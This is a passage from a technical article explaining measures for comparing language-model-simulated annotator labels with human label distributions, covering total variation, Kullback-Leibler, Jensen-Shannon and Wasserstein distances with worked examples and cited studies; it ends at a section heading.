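# Metrics for Comparing Simulated and Human Annotator Label Distributions

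## Human labels, simulated annotators and what is being compared

Companies that build language models and content filters depend on annotators, people who read texts and label them as toxic, helpful, ironic or harmful. Annotators often disagree, and collecting several opinions on every text costs money, so researchers have begun to ask language models for the labels instead. A simulator is a language model together with the procedure (the prompt, the description of a person, the sampling method) that produces these substitute labels. Researchers usually check whether a simulator picks the answer that most humans picked. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* that a model can pass this check while missing the disagreement altogether. It is harder to check whether simulated labels spread out as human labels do, and several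 measures exist for this.

A human label distribution, also known as a soft label, lists the share of annotators who chose each answer. For example, suppose five annotators rate the harmfulness of a comment under a news story, "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote", on a scale of 1 (not harmful), 2 (slightly harmful), 3 (moderately harmful) and 4 (very harmful). If two choose 1 and one each chooses 2, 3 and 4, the distribution is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The most common label is "not harmful", but the distribution also shows that three of the five saw some harm.

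In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), raters labelled 25,500 comments on a four-point scale (very toxic, toxic, unsure, not toxic). Each comment received 15 ratings, five from each of three pools of raters. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) holds more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Disagreement stayed high even with so many raters per conversation. Adding raters makes the estimate of disagreement more precise but does not eliminate the disagreement.

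### The table of annotators and items

Annotation data form a table with one row per annotator and one column per item to label. The invented table below covers three comments, starting with the one about voting. Each cell holds the human's label and then the label from a simulated annotator, a language model that imitates that person.

| Annotator | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
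| Ana | 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Ben | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| Chloe | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Dev | 3 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| Ema | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 4 |

One can compare the human and simulated tables at three levels. At the simplest level, one compares the marginal distribution of each column, ignoring who gave which label. In this table, the simulated marginals match the human ones exactly, since on every comment as many simulated annotators as humans chose each label.

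The next level compares the joint distribution, which is the pattern of answers across columns. Ana is lenient about both of the first two comments and Ema is severe about both. Their simulated counterparts do not reproduce this pattern, since simulated Ana labels the first comment "not harmful" and the second "very harmful", while simulated Ema finds both only slightly harmful. The most demanding comparison is cell by cell, between each simulated annotator's label and the label given by the person it imitates. On the two disputed comments, these labels match in three cells out of ten.

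A simulator that gets every cell right also gets the joint distribution right, and one that gets the joint distribution right also gets the marginals right. The reverse does not hold in either case, as the table shows. Which of the three a simulator needs to get right depends on the use. The marginals are enough to estimate what share of readers would find a comment harmful. Estimating how many readers would object to both of two comments requires the joint distribution, and filling in an answer that a particular person skipped requires the cells.

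The human data also limit the choice. Real tables are mostly blank because each annotator sees only some of the items. For example, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) collected opinions on 235 books from 346 people, who rated 26 books each, so only about a ninth of the cells are filled. Many datasets give only the totals for each item, or only the majority label, so nobody can check each annotator's row. Partly for this reason, Plank (2022) urges researchers to release the labels of individual annotators in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*.

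### Mean, variance, entropy and correlation

A distribution is a list of shares that add up to one. Its mean is the sum of each label multiplied by its share, which for the comment about voting gives 0.4×1 + 0.2×2 + 0.2×3 + 0.2×4 = 2.2. The calculation assumes the steps on the scale are equal, so going from "not" to "slightly" harmful counts as much as going from "moderately" to "very".

Variance measures spread around the mean. It is the average squared distance of the labels from the mean, weighted by each label's share. For the same comment, the variance is 1.36. If there are only two labels, coded 0 and 1, and a share p of annotators chooses 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when opinion splits evenly. A simulator can match the mean closely but still get the spread wrong. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality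 surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average human response more accurately than models trained specially on behavioural data, but tended to understate how much people differ.

Entropy also measures spread, but without treating the labels as numbers. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the labels. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees, as on Comment 3, and with four labels it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each label gets a quarter of the votes. The comment about voting has an entropy of 1.92 bits. Entropy stays the same when labels swap shares, as Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) demonstrate on model output in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*. If 80% of humans call a comment offensive and 20% call it inoffensive, while simulated annotators split the opposite way, the two entropies are equal even though the majorities disagree.

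Correlation measures how two lists of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among the humans in the table, the labels on Comments 1 and 2 correlate at 0.94, since people who are severe about one are severe about the other. Among the simulated annotators, they correlate at 0.10. One can also compute a correlation over items, for instance to check whether comments with high human variance also have high simulated variance.

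### What human disagreement contains

All these comparisons take the human labels as the target, so it matters why annotators disagree. Plank uses the term "human label variation" for differences that arise even when everybody gives their best judgement, because the text is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain, people truly disagree, or more than one answer is correct. She distinguishes this variation from errors, such as slips of attention, but a majority vote discards both.

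Separating them is hard in practice. In their survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the data, the task design and the annotators themselves. Group identity and moral values shift labels systematically, but people also contradict themselves. In work by Abercrombie and colleagues that the survey cites, annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Ni and colleagues, drawing on earlier analyses, attribute most disagreement to systematic causes such as ambiguity and context, and less to carelessness. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, the annotation team manually sorted a limited set of disagreements by source. Some were mistakes. In others, both answers were correct or the disagreement followed from an earlier one about the same comment, and the rest fitted none of these categories. The team often found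 it difficult to assign a category.

Allowing annotators only one answer can also distort the recorded labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model each annotator as having a set of answers that seem reasonable, from which they must choose one. They write the observed distribution as O = F(Eθ), where θ is the share of people who hold each set of reasonable answers, E adds errors of attention, and F describes how people choose when they must give a single answer. Suppose 40% of annotators consider only "harmful" defensible, 30% only "not harmful", and 30% would accept either. Even without errors, the recorded share for "harmful" could fall anywhere between 40% and 70%, depending on how the last group chooses. A simulator could represent everyone's views correctly but appear wrong because it chooses differently when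 both answers are acceptable. A simulator that matched the recorded shares exactly would have reproduced the annotators' errors and forced choices along with their opinions.

### How to read a distribution out of a model

The simulated labels also depend on how one collects them. Researchers use four main methods.

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, first computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt stops just where the answer should begin, a researcher can look up the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" and rescale them to add up to one, which gives the whole distribution from a single query. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out two limitations in *Survey Response Generation*. Models tuned to follow instructions may begin with words like "My answer is", so that the first token is not an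 answer, and some providers reveal only the 20 most likely tokens.

**Repeated sampling** means asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. The model picks each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time. For one-token answers at a temperature of one, the counts should approach the token probabilities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) checked this on multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and found that the two stay close. This check compares two measurements of the same model, so it does not show whether either resembles human answers.

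**Many personas.** Each query can include a different persona (a description of a person to imitate), and each persona answers once. Ahnert and colleagues wrote personas for individual respondents in four political surveys, using a random sample of 500 people for one of them, and generated 32 million simulated answers. This method fills in the rows of the table, so it allows comparison with particular people. It can also be combined with the other methods, since each persona can return probabilities instead of a single choice.

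**Stated percentages.** The researcher asks the model directly for the distribution. The prompt in *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) includes the instruction "Estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option." The model describes a group instead of playing one of its members. Researchers call the result a verbalized distribution. It gives the share of each label for an item, but no labels from individual annotators.

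Meister and colleagues showed that these methods can give very different results. They first tested a biased coin, giving the model the probability of heads in the prompt and telling it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the given values. The model came much closer when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the distribution.

They then tested opinions by asking models to answer as various demographic groups, using American survey questions, cross-national survey questions and the book ratings. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' distributions and the human ones. This distance is the share of labels that would have to change to make two distributions equal, so lower is better.

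| Model | Token probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Giving every option the same share scores 0.363. On the same questions and groups, GPT-4 does much worse than this uniform baseline by one method and clearly better by another. The token probabilities do badly partly because they are overconfident, concentrating on one or two answers. Flattening them with a temperature adjustment brought GPT-4 down to 0.273, but Llama 3 only to 0.469. The sequences are also subject to sampling error, since even 30 draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for how much worse the sequences do than the stated percentages. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus,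 the distance was 44% larger when the model generated answers than when it stated percentages.

These are old models, but later work mostly agrees. Hu and colleagues found that stated percentages did better than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they compared, while base models, which lack that extra training, did reasonably well with token probabilities. Ni and colleagues compared stated proportions with ten repeated samples on hate speech, emotion and chatbot helpfulness. On randomly chosen items, the stated proportions were closer to the human shares in 92.5% of comparisons, but they predicted the majority label better in only 28.3%. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model that named one travel destination at a time kept naming the same few places, whereas its stated distributions covered 34 or 35.

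Pavlovic and Poesio got the opposite result. With GPT-3.5 on three datasets of offensive and abusive language, repeated sampling and token probabilities both came closer to the annotators than stated percentages did. On tweets about Brexit, the total variation distance was about 0.13 for the first two and 0.36 for stated percentages. They attribute the difference mainly to items on which all the annotators agreed, which made up 69% of the Brexit data. A model matches such an item exactly if it gives the annotators' answer in all ten samples, but not if it spreads its stated percentages over more than one label. This cannot be the full explanation, because stated proportions did better on Ni and colleagues' random items, many of which also had full agreement. The model and the prompt probably matter as well. A score describes a simulator, meaning the model and the read-out together, so "GPT-4's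 distance from human opinion" has no single value.

### Two simulators for one comment

Suppose now that two simulators label the comment about voting, with the following results.

| | Not harmful (1) | Slightly (2) | Moderately (3) | Very (4) | Mean | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.36 | 1.92 |
| Simulator A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.21 | 1.97 |
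| Simulator B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.45 | 1.97 |

Both simulators move a tenth of the labels out of "not harmful". Simulator A moves them one step, to "slightly harmful", and simulator B moves them three steps, to the far end of the scale. The two resulting distributions have the same entropy because they contain the same four shares in a different order. Their means differ because B moves the labels further. Whether B counts as the worse simulator depends on whether the measure accounts for the order of the labels.

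## Jensen-Shannon divergence and other distances that ignore label order

The measures in this section all give simulators A and B the same score, although B moves its labels further along the scale. Each measure compares the human and simulated shares for one label at a time and adds up the results, so reordering the labels doesn't change the score. These measures suit labels with no natural order, such as a list of emotions. On a scale from "not" to "very" harmful, they ignore the order of the labels, which the Wasserstein distance (covered in the next section) takes into account. In the formulas below, p is the share of humans who chose a label, q is the simulated share, and Σ adds over the labels.

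### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

For simulator A this gives ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) = 0.1. The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced label twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. Some papers leave out the half and report the Manhattan, or L1, distance, which runs from 0 to 2.

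Total variation also limits a simulator's error on the combined share of any group of labels. With a total variation of 0.1, no such share can be off by more than ten percentage points. Among the humans, 40% found the comment moderately or very harmful. Simulator A also gives 40%, and simulator B gives 50%.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence and cross-entropy

Kullback-Leibler divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

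KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

For simulator A, the two labels with correct shares contribute nothing, and the other two contribute 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3) = 0.166 − 0.117 = 0.049 bits. The sum over all labels is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

One can read this number as surprise. If a simulator gives a label probability q, seeing a human choose that label carries a surprise of −log₂ q, which is 1 bit for a probability of a half and 2 bits for a quarter. The average surprise over all the human labels is the cross-entropy:

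H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q

Because annotators disagree, even a perfect simulator has a cross-entropy above zero, equal to the entropy of the human labels. For simulator A, the cross-entropy is 1.971 bits and the human entropy is 1.922 bits. The difference, 0.049 bits, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which compares image classifiers with human labels, reports both measures and notes that they differ only by the human entropy. That entropy is the same for every simulator tested on the same items, so the two measures rank simulators identically. Cross-entropy is harder to interpret because a perfect simulator scores 1.92 on the voting comment and 0 on a comment that everyone labels "very harmful". A high average may therefore only mean that the annotators disagreed a lot.

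Both measures depend on which distribution comes first. Swapping the human distribution and simulator A's raises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from 0.049 to 0.051. A much bigger problem is that the divergence becomes infinite when the simulator never picks a label that humans used. Suppose simulator C gives the four labels shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. A fifth of the humans chose the fourth label, "very harmful", so the sum contains 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0), which is infinite. One such item also makes the average over a thousand items infinite.

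An unlimited penalty is reasonable for a forecaster who says an event is impossible and is wrong. But when researchers estimate a model's probabilities by counting repeated samples, a label can get a zero by chance. If a model picks "very harmful" with a probability of 0.1, it has a 35% chance of never picking that label in ten samples.

A common fix is to replace each zero with a tiny number, but then the score depends on the number chosen. In *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) report a cross-entropy of 2.7631 for a case where humans split 90/10 and the model predicts 100/0. The exact value is infinite. The reported value equals 0.1 × −ln(10⁻¹²), which is what replacing the zero with 10⁻¹² would give. Replacing it with 10⁻⁶ would have given 1.38.

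### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

For the humans and simulator A, the average distribution is (0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2). The humans diverge from it by 0.0127 bits and simulator A by 0.0122, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, their mean, is 0.0124 bits. For simulator C, the average still gives "very harmful" a share of 0.1, half of the human share, which avoids the division by zero. Each label's share in the average is at least half its share in either distribution, so no ratio can exceed 2 and no base-2 logarithm can exceed 1. The divergence is therefore at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the two distributions have no labels in common. It is also symmetric.

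The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two distributions' entropies. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) uses this form and describes the divergence as a measure of how separable the distributions are. If someone flips a coin to pick either a human or a simulated annotator and then reveals only the label, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that the label provides about who produced it. At 0.0124 bits, the label provides almost no information about its source.

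| Measure (base-2 logarithms) | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Kullback-Leibler, humans first | 0.049 | 0.049 | infinite |
| Kullback-Leibler, simulator first | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.351 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.971 | 1.971 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.0124 | 0.0124 | 0.1145 |

Simulator C misplaces twice as many labels as A, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence is about nine times as large. Most of the extra divergence comes from the label C left out.

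### Sensitivity to rare labels

Two simulators with the same total variation distance from the human label distribution can have very different Jensen-Shannon divergences from it. At a total variation distance of 0.1, the divergence can be anywhere from 0.0072 to 0.1 bits, depending on which labels the distributions differ on.

For a question with two answers, "toxic" and "not toxic", the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0519 bits if no human says "toxic" and 10% of simulated annotators do. It is 0.0073 bits if 50% of humans and 60% of simulated annotators say "toxic". The error is ten percentage points in both cases, but the first divergence is about seven times as large because the divergence depends on the ratio between the two shares, and 60% is only a fifth more than 50%.

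Jensen-Shannon divergence suits someone checking whether a comment frightens anybody at all, since for them the gap between 0% and 10% matters more than the gap between 50% and 60%. Total variation treats the two gaps equally, so it is a better match for estimating the overall share of readers who object.

The sensitivity does harm when the human zero is itself an accident. Five annotators will all miss a label that a tenth of the population would choose 59% of the time. A simulator that correctly gives that label 10% then pays the heavy penalty for being right. (The section on sampling error returns to the bias that small groups of annotators cause.)

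Chi-square divergence, Σ (q − p)²/p, is even more sensitive to rare labels because it divides each squared error by the human share. Raising a label from 2% to 12% adds about thirteen times as much divergence as raising one from 50% to 60%, compared with four times for Jensen-Shannon. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, used both measures to compare six models with a published survey of 20 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for attacks. The models looked close to the humans by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but chi-square showed large mismatches for most of them and put them in a markedly different order. Giarimpampa and colleagues attribute this to the models getting the general shape right but putting too much probability on options that few practitioners chose.

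With many labels, it can help to compare parts of the distributions separately. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asks models to spread probability over 300 airports, then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the whole distribution, for the five most likely airports, and for the rest. It rescales the shares in each of the two parts to add up to one. The two partial scores do not add up to the total, but they help show whether two distributions differ in their favourites or only in the long tail.

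### Divergence or distance, bits or nats

Many researchers report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is called the Jensen-Shannon distance. Many also use natural logarithms instead of base 2, which gives the divergence in nats instead of bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats). These two choices give Simulator A four possible scores.

| Version | Simulator A | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
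| Divergence, base 2 | 0.0124 | 1 |
| Divergence, natural logarithm | 0.0086 | 0.693 |
| Distance, base 2 | 0.1115 | 1 |
| Distance, natural logarithm | 0.0928 | 0.833 |

The abbreviation JSD can stand for any of these. In *Threading the Needle* (2025) it means the square root, and in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) it means the base-2 divergence without the root. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) also takes the root and notes that the upper limit is 1 with base-2 logarithms. *GAIN* (2026) subtracts the base-2 divergence from 1 to get a similarity, so higher is better and simulator A would score 0.988. A reader who does not check the formula could judge the same simulator to be nearly perfect or mediocre.

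Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't change rankings. Taking the square root of the divergence to get the distance preserves the order of simulators on a single item, but it can reverse their order when scores are averaged over items. Suppose one simulator has a divergence of 0.04 on each of two items, and another has 0 on one and 0.09 on the other. The first has the lower average divergence (0.040 against 0.045), but the second has the lower average distance (0.15 against 0.20). The square root gives large errors less weight, so it favours simulators that are badly wrong on a few items over those that are slightly wrong on all of them.

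The Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, obeys the triangle inequality, but the divergence itself does not. The inequality says that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. With two labels, the divergence between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1 bit, but each is only 0.311 bits from (0.5, 0.5), so the detour adds up to 0.623 bits. With square roots, each step is 0.558 and the detour adds up to 1.116, which is more than the direct distance of 1. The inequality is needed to chain comparisons. Under total variation or the Jensen-Shannon distance, if a simulator is within 0.1 of a panel of annotators and the panel is within 0.1 of the population, then the simulator is within 0.2 of the population. The divergence doesn't guarantee this.

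### Which properties should a measure have?

Rizzi and colleagues listed properties that a measure of disagreement should have and checked four measures against them for questions with two labels. The properties include symmetry, fixed limits, the triangle inequality and giving every perfect prediction the same score. Another, which they call fair penalization, is that a prediction with a smaller absolute error always gets a better score. By their account, Manhattan and Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) have all the properties, cross-entropy lacks nearly all of them, and Jensen-Shannon divergence lacks three, including fair penalization.

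Their counterexample has humans split 90/10. One model predicts 100/0 and another predicts 70/30.

| Measure | Predicts 100/0 | Predicts 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cross-entropy, as printed | 2.7631 | 0.4414 |
| Jensen-Shannon, as printed | 0.1897 | 0.1801 |
| Jensen-Shannon, from the printed formula (nats) | 0.0360 | 0.0324 |

The model that predicts 100/0 is off by only ten points, so it scores better on total variation. The model that is off by twenty scores better on both cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence. The paper's formula for Jensen-Shannon divergence has no square root and gives 0.0360 and 0.0324 with natural logarithms, but the printed values are the square roots of these. The counterexample still holds, because taking the square root does not change which model scores better on a single item. The paper also states that the divergence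 satisfies the triangle inequality, but only its square root does.

Another entry in their table is wrong. They call a measure transitive if, whenever a target is closer to prediction q than to prediction r, q is also closer to r than the target is. They say Manhattan and Euclidean distance have this property, but none of the four measures does. Suppose 50% of humans choose a label and the two predictions are 40% and 70%. The target is 10 points from the first prediction and 20 points from the second, but the predictions are 30 points apart.

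The case against Jensen-Shannon therefore depends mostly on fair penalization, which requires that only absolute error count. Total variation meets this requirement by design, but whether only absolute error should count is the point in dispute. In the 90/10 example, one model erases the minority and the other triples it. Someone who simulates annotators to preserve disagreement could reasonably consider the erasure worse and therefore prefer Jensen-Shannon's ranking. The objections to cross-entropy are stronger, because its scores depend on how software treats zeros and its value for a perfect prediction changes from item to item.

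The choice of measure mattered in practice when Rizzi and colleagues rescored the 2023 Learning With Disagreements competition, in which systems predict how annotators split. The organisers had used cross-entropy as the main measure on four datasets of two-label questions, such as whether a text is hate speech.

| Measures compared | Teams whose rank changed | Average change in position |
|---|---|---|
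| Cross-entropy and Manhattan | 79% | 2.1 |
| Cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon | 75% | 2.0 |
| Manhattan and Jensen-Shannon | 21% | 0.4 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 2% | 0.1 |

Replacing cross-entropy changed the position of most entries in the table, though usually by only a couple of places. The other measures largely agreed. With two labels, Euclidean distance is always Manhattan distance divided by √2, so the 2% presumably comes from ties or rounding. Pavlovic and Poesio found a similar difference between measures when they varied the temperature of GPT-3.5 on the tweets about Brexit. With repeated sampling, cross-entropy was much lower, and so better, at a temperature near zero (0.25) than at a temperature of 2 (0.52), while Manhattan distance was almost the same (0.26 and 0.25).

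With more than two labels, Rizzi and colleagues found faults in their preferred measures too. If humans split (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the predictions (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4) have the same Manhattan distance of 0.8, although only the first gets the majority label right. Their Jensen-Shannon divergences are also nearly equal, at 0.149 and 0.154 bits. Researchers who care about the majority label have to check it separately.

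The organisers acted on the criticism by dropping cross-entropy from the third edition of the contest, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025). That edition used Manhattan distance for irony and textual inference, whose labels have no order, and Wasserstein distance for ratings of sarcasm and paraphrase.

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon usually lead to similar conclusions in other recent comparisons too. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, scored 13 models on judging whether a sentence or a photograph supports a statement. The same model ranked best on both measures for sentences, and the same was true for photographs. For sentences, the models in second and fourth place swapped, but they were only 0.006 apart on one measure and 0.005 on the other. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates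 on Migration* (2025) compares humans with an ensemble of models on fine-grained labels. Total variation was 0.49 between the ensemble and humans and 0.45 between groups of humans, while Jensen-Shannon was 0.39 and 0.35. By either measure, the ensemble differed from the humans only slightly more than the humans differed from each other.

### ChaosNLI and its human reference

Much of the current practice goes back to ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a text makes a statement true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 people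 Nie and colleagues asked chose neutral.

They collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from three older datasets. Two of these, SNLI and MNLI, use the three labels above, and they chose items from these on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The third, αNLI, asks which of two events better explains how one situation led to another. They compared the human label shares with the probabilities from language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, using the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The paper gives the range of this distance as 0 to 1, but the printed values fit natural logarithms, which give a maximum of 0.833.

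To find out what score a good simulator could achieve, the researchers recruited 100 new annotators for 200 items from each dataset and measured the distance between the two human groups' label distributions.

| Jensen-Shannon distance from the human labels | αNLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every label | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| Best model | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| Second group of 100 humans | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

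On MNLI, no model did better than a uniform distribution over the labels. Accuracy was a poor predictor of distance, since RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy on the MNLI majority label but a distance of 0.311. The human figures are for groups of 100 annotators, and the distances between smaller groups would be larger.

Nie and colleagues also reported Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the two measures sometimes led to different conclusions. On αNLI, the smaller version of BERT tied on Jensen-Shannon distance with a baseline that gives every label an equal share (both 0.321), but its Kullback-Leibler divergence was 3.80, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. Kullback-Leibler divergence, unlike Jensen-Shannon distance, has no limit on the penalty for each item, so a model scores this badly when it gives almost no probability to answers that many people chose. On SNLI and MNLI, DistilBERT,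 a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest accuracy of all the models but the best Kullback-Leibler divergence, probably because it spread its probability more evenly and so avoided extreme penalties.

The human reference of 0.070 on MNLI is a distance, so it can't be compared directly with divergences reported without the square root. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models that write out their reasoning before answering, and their scores appear to be divergences of this kind. Before reasoning, the models scored between 0.077 and 0.095 on MNLI, close to 0.091, the square of the equal-shares figure in the table. The best score after reasoning was 0.072. If that is a divergence, it corresponds to a distance of about 0.27, much nearer to equal shares than to a second group of humans. Whichever version the study used,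 reasoning lowered the score for almost every model and dataset, even in some cases where accuracy fell. One model's accuracy on MNLI dropped from 69% to 64% while its divergence improved from 0.093 to 0.080.

A distance can also be made easier to interpret by converting it into a number of human labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses the squared Euclidean distance, Σ (p − q)², because its expected value for a random sample of people is easy to calculate. If k people label an item, the expected squared distance between their label shares and the full human distribution is (1 − Σ p²)/k. For the voting comment, 1 − Σ p² is 0.72. Simulator A has a squared distance of 0.02, so on this one comment it does as well as 0.72/0.02 = 36 randomly chosen people would on average.

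Real models do far worse. Li and colleagues collected one label per ChaosNLI item from each of 32 models and used the label shares as the simulated distribution. Averaged over items, this distribution was only as accurate as one built from 2.3 human labels on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on αNLI. Averaging across models cannot remove errors that most of them share, and the models tend to make the same mistakes. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised the figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

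## Wasserstein distance for ordered ratings

The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement that turns one distribution into another. Movement is measured as the share of labels moved times the number of steps they move, a product that *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes as "work". To turn simulator A's distribution into the human one, a tenth of the labels has to move one step, from "slightly harmful" to "not harmful", so the distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. For simulator B, a tenth of the labels has to move three steps, so the distance is 0.3. The Wasserstein distance is also called the earth mover's distance or match distance.

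### Adding up cumulative shares

On an ordered scale with equal steps, nobody has to search for the cheapest set of moves. The cumulative share at a label is the share of annotators who chose that label or a lower one. If P is the cumulative share among humans and Q the cumulative share among simulated annotators, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all labels:

W = Σ |P − Q|

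| Share choosing this label or lower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Distance from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | |
| Simulator A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.1 |
| Simulator B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3 |
| Simulator C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3 |

The formula works because each difference is the share of labels that must move one step across the boundary between two neighbouring ratings. Simulator B has too few labels at 1, by a tenth of the total, so a tenth must move from 2 to 1. It is also short by a tenth at 2 or lower and at 3 or lower, so a tenth must move from 3 to 2 and a tenth from 4 to 3.

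Simulator C, which never picks "very harmful", has the same Wasserstein distance as B, although it does much worse on total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence. C has more labels to move than B, but each moves fewer steps. Moving a tenth of C's labels one step and another tenth two steps gives the same total as moving a tenth of B's labels three steps.

Another way to compute the distance is to sort ten human and ten simulated annotators separately from most lenient to most severe, pair them in order, and average the gaps between their ratings. For simulator B, three of the ten pairs differ by one step, which again gives 0.3. Because the pairs are matched by rank rather than identity, the distance can be zero even if every simulated annotator gives a different label from the person it imitates.

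With two labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", the Wasserstein distance is the absolute difference between the human and simulated shares of either label. This equals the total variation distance and half the Manhattan distance, so the Wasserstein distance adds nothing to these simpler measures. On a longer scale, every misplaced label moves at least one step and at most the whole length, so the Wasserstein distance lies between the total variation distance and the total variation distance times the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other. Simulator A is at the bottom of that range and simulator B is at the top.

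### How far apart are the labels?

The formula above assumes that neighbouring labels are one unit apart. Leonardelli and colleagues used this spacing for the rating tasks in their competition, and most studies do the same. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) makes the spacing explicit by multiplying each cumulative difference by a "semantic distance" between the two neighbouring labels.

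The step from "not harmful" to "slightly harmful" might matter most, because it decides whether there is any harm at all. If that step is worth four units and the others one each, simulator A's distance from the human distribution is 0.4, B's is 0.6 and C's is still 0.3, so C is now closer than A. B is never closer than A under any spacing, because B's labels cross the same boundary as A's and then two more. Conclusions that hold under every reasonable spacing are safer than those that depend on a particular one.

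*On Variants of Root Normalised Order-aware Divergence* (Sakai, 2022) derives the spacing from the data by setting the distance between two neighbouring labels to half the sum of their human shares. For the comment about voting, the first step would have length 0.3 and the other two 0.2 each. The drawback is that the length of the same step then varies from item to item. Sakai tried this spacing in another order-aware measure, which weights squared errors by the distance between labels, and found that it did not make system rankings more stable across sets of test items. Sakai's table also lists the normalised Wasserstein distance as not assuming equal spacing, but the formula beside it gives every step the same weight.

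### Answers with no place on the scale

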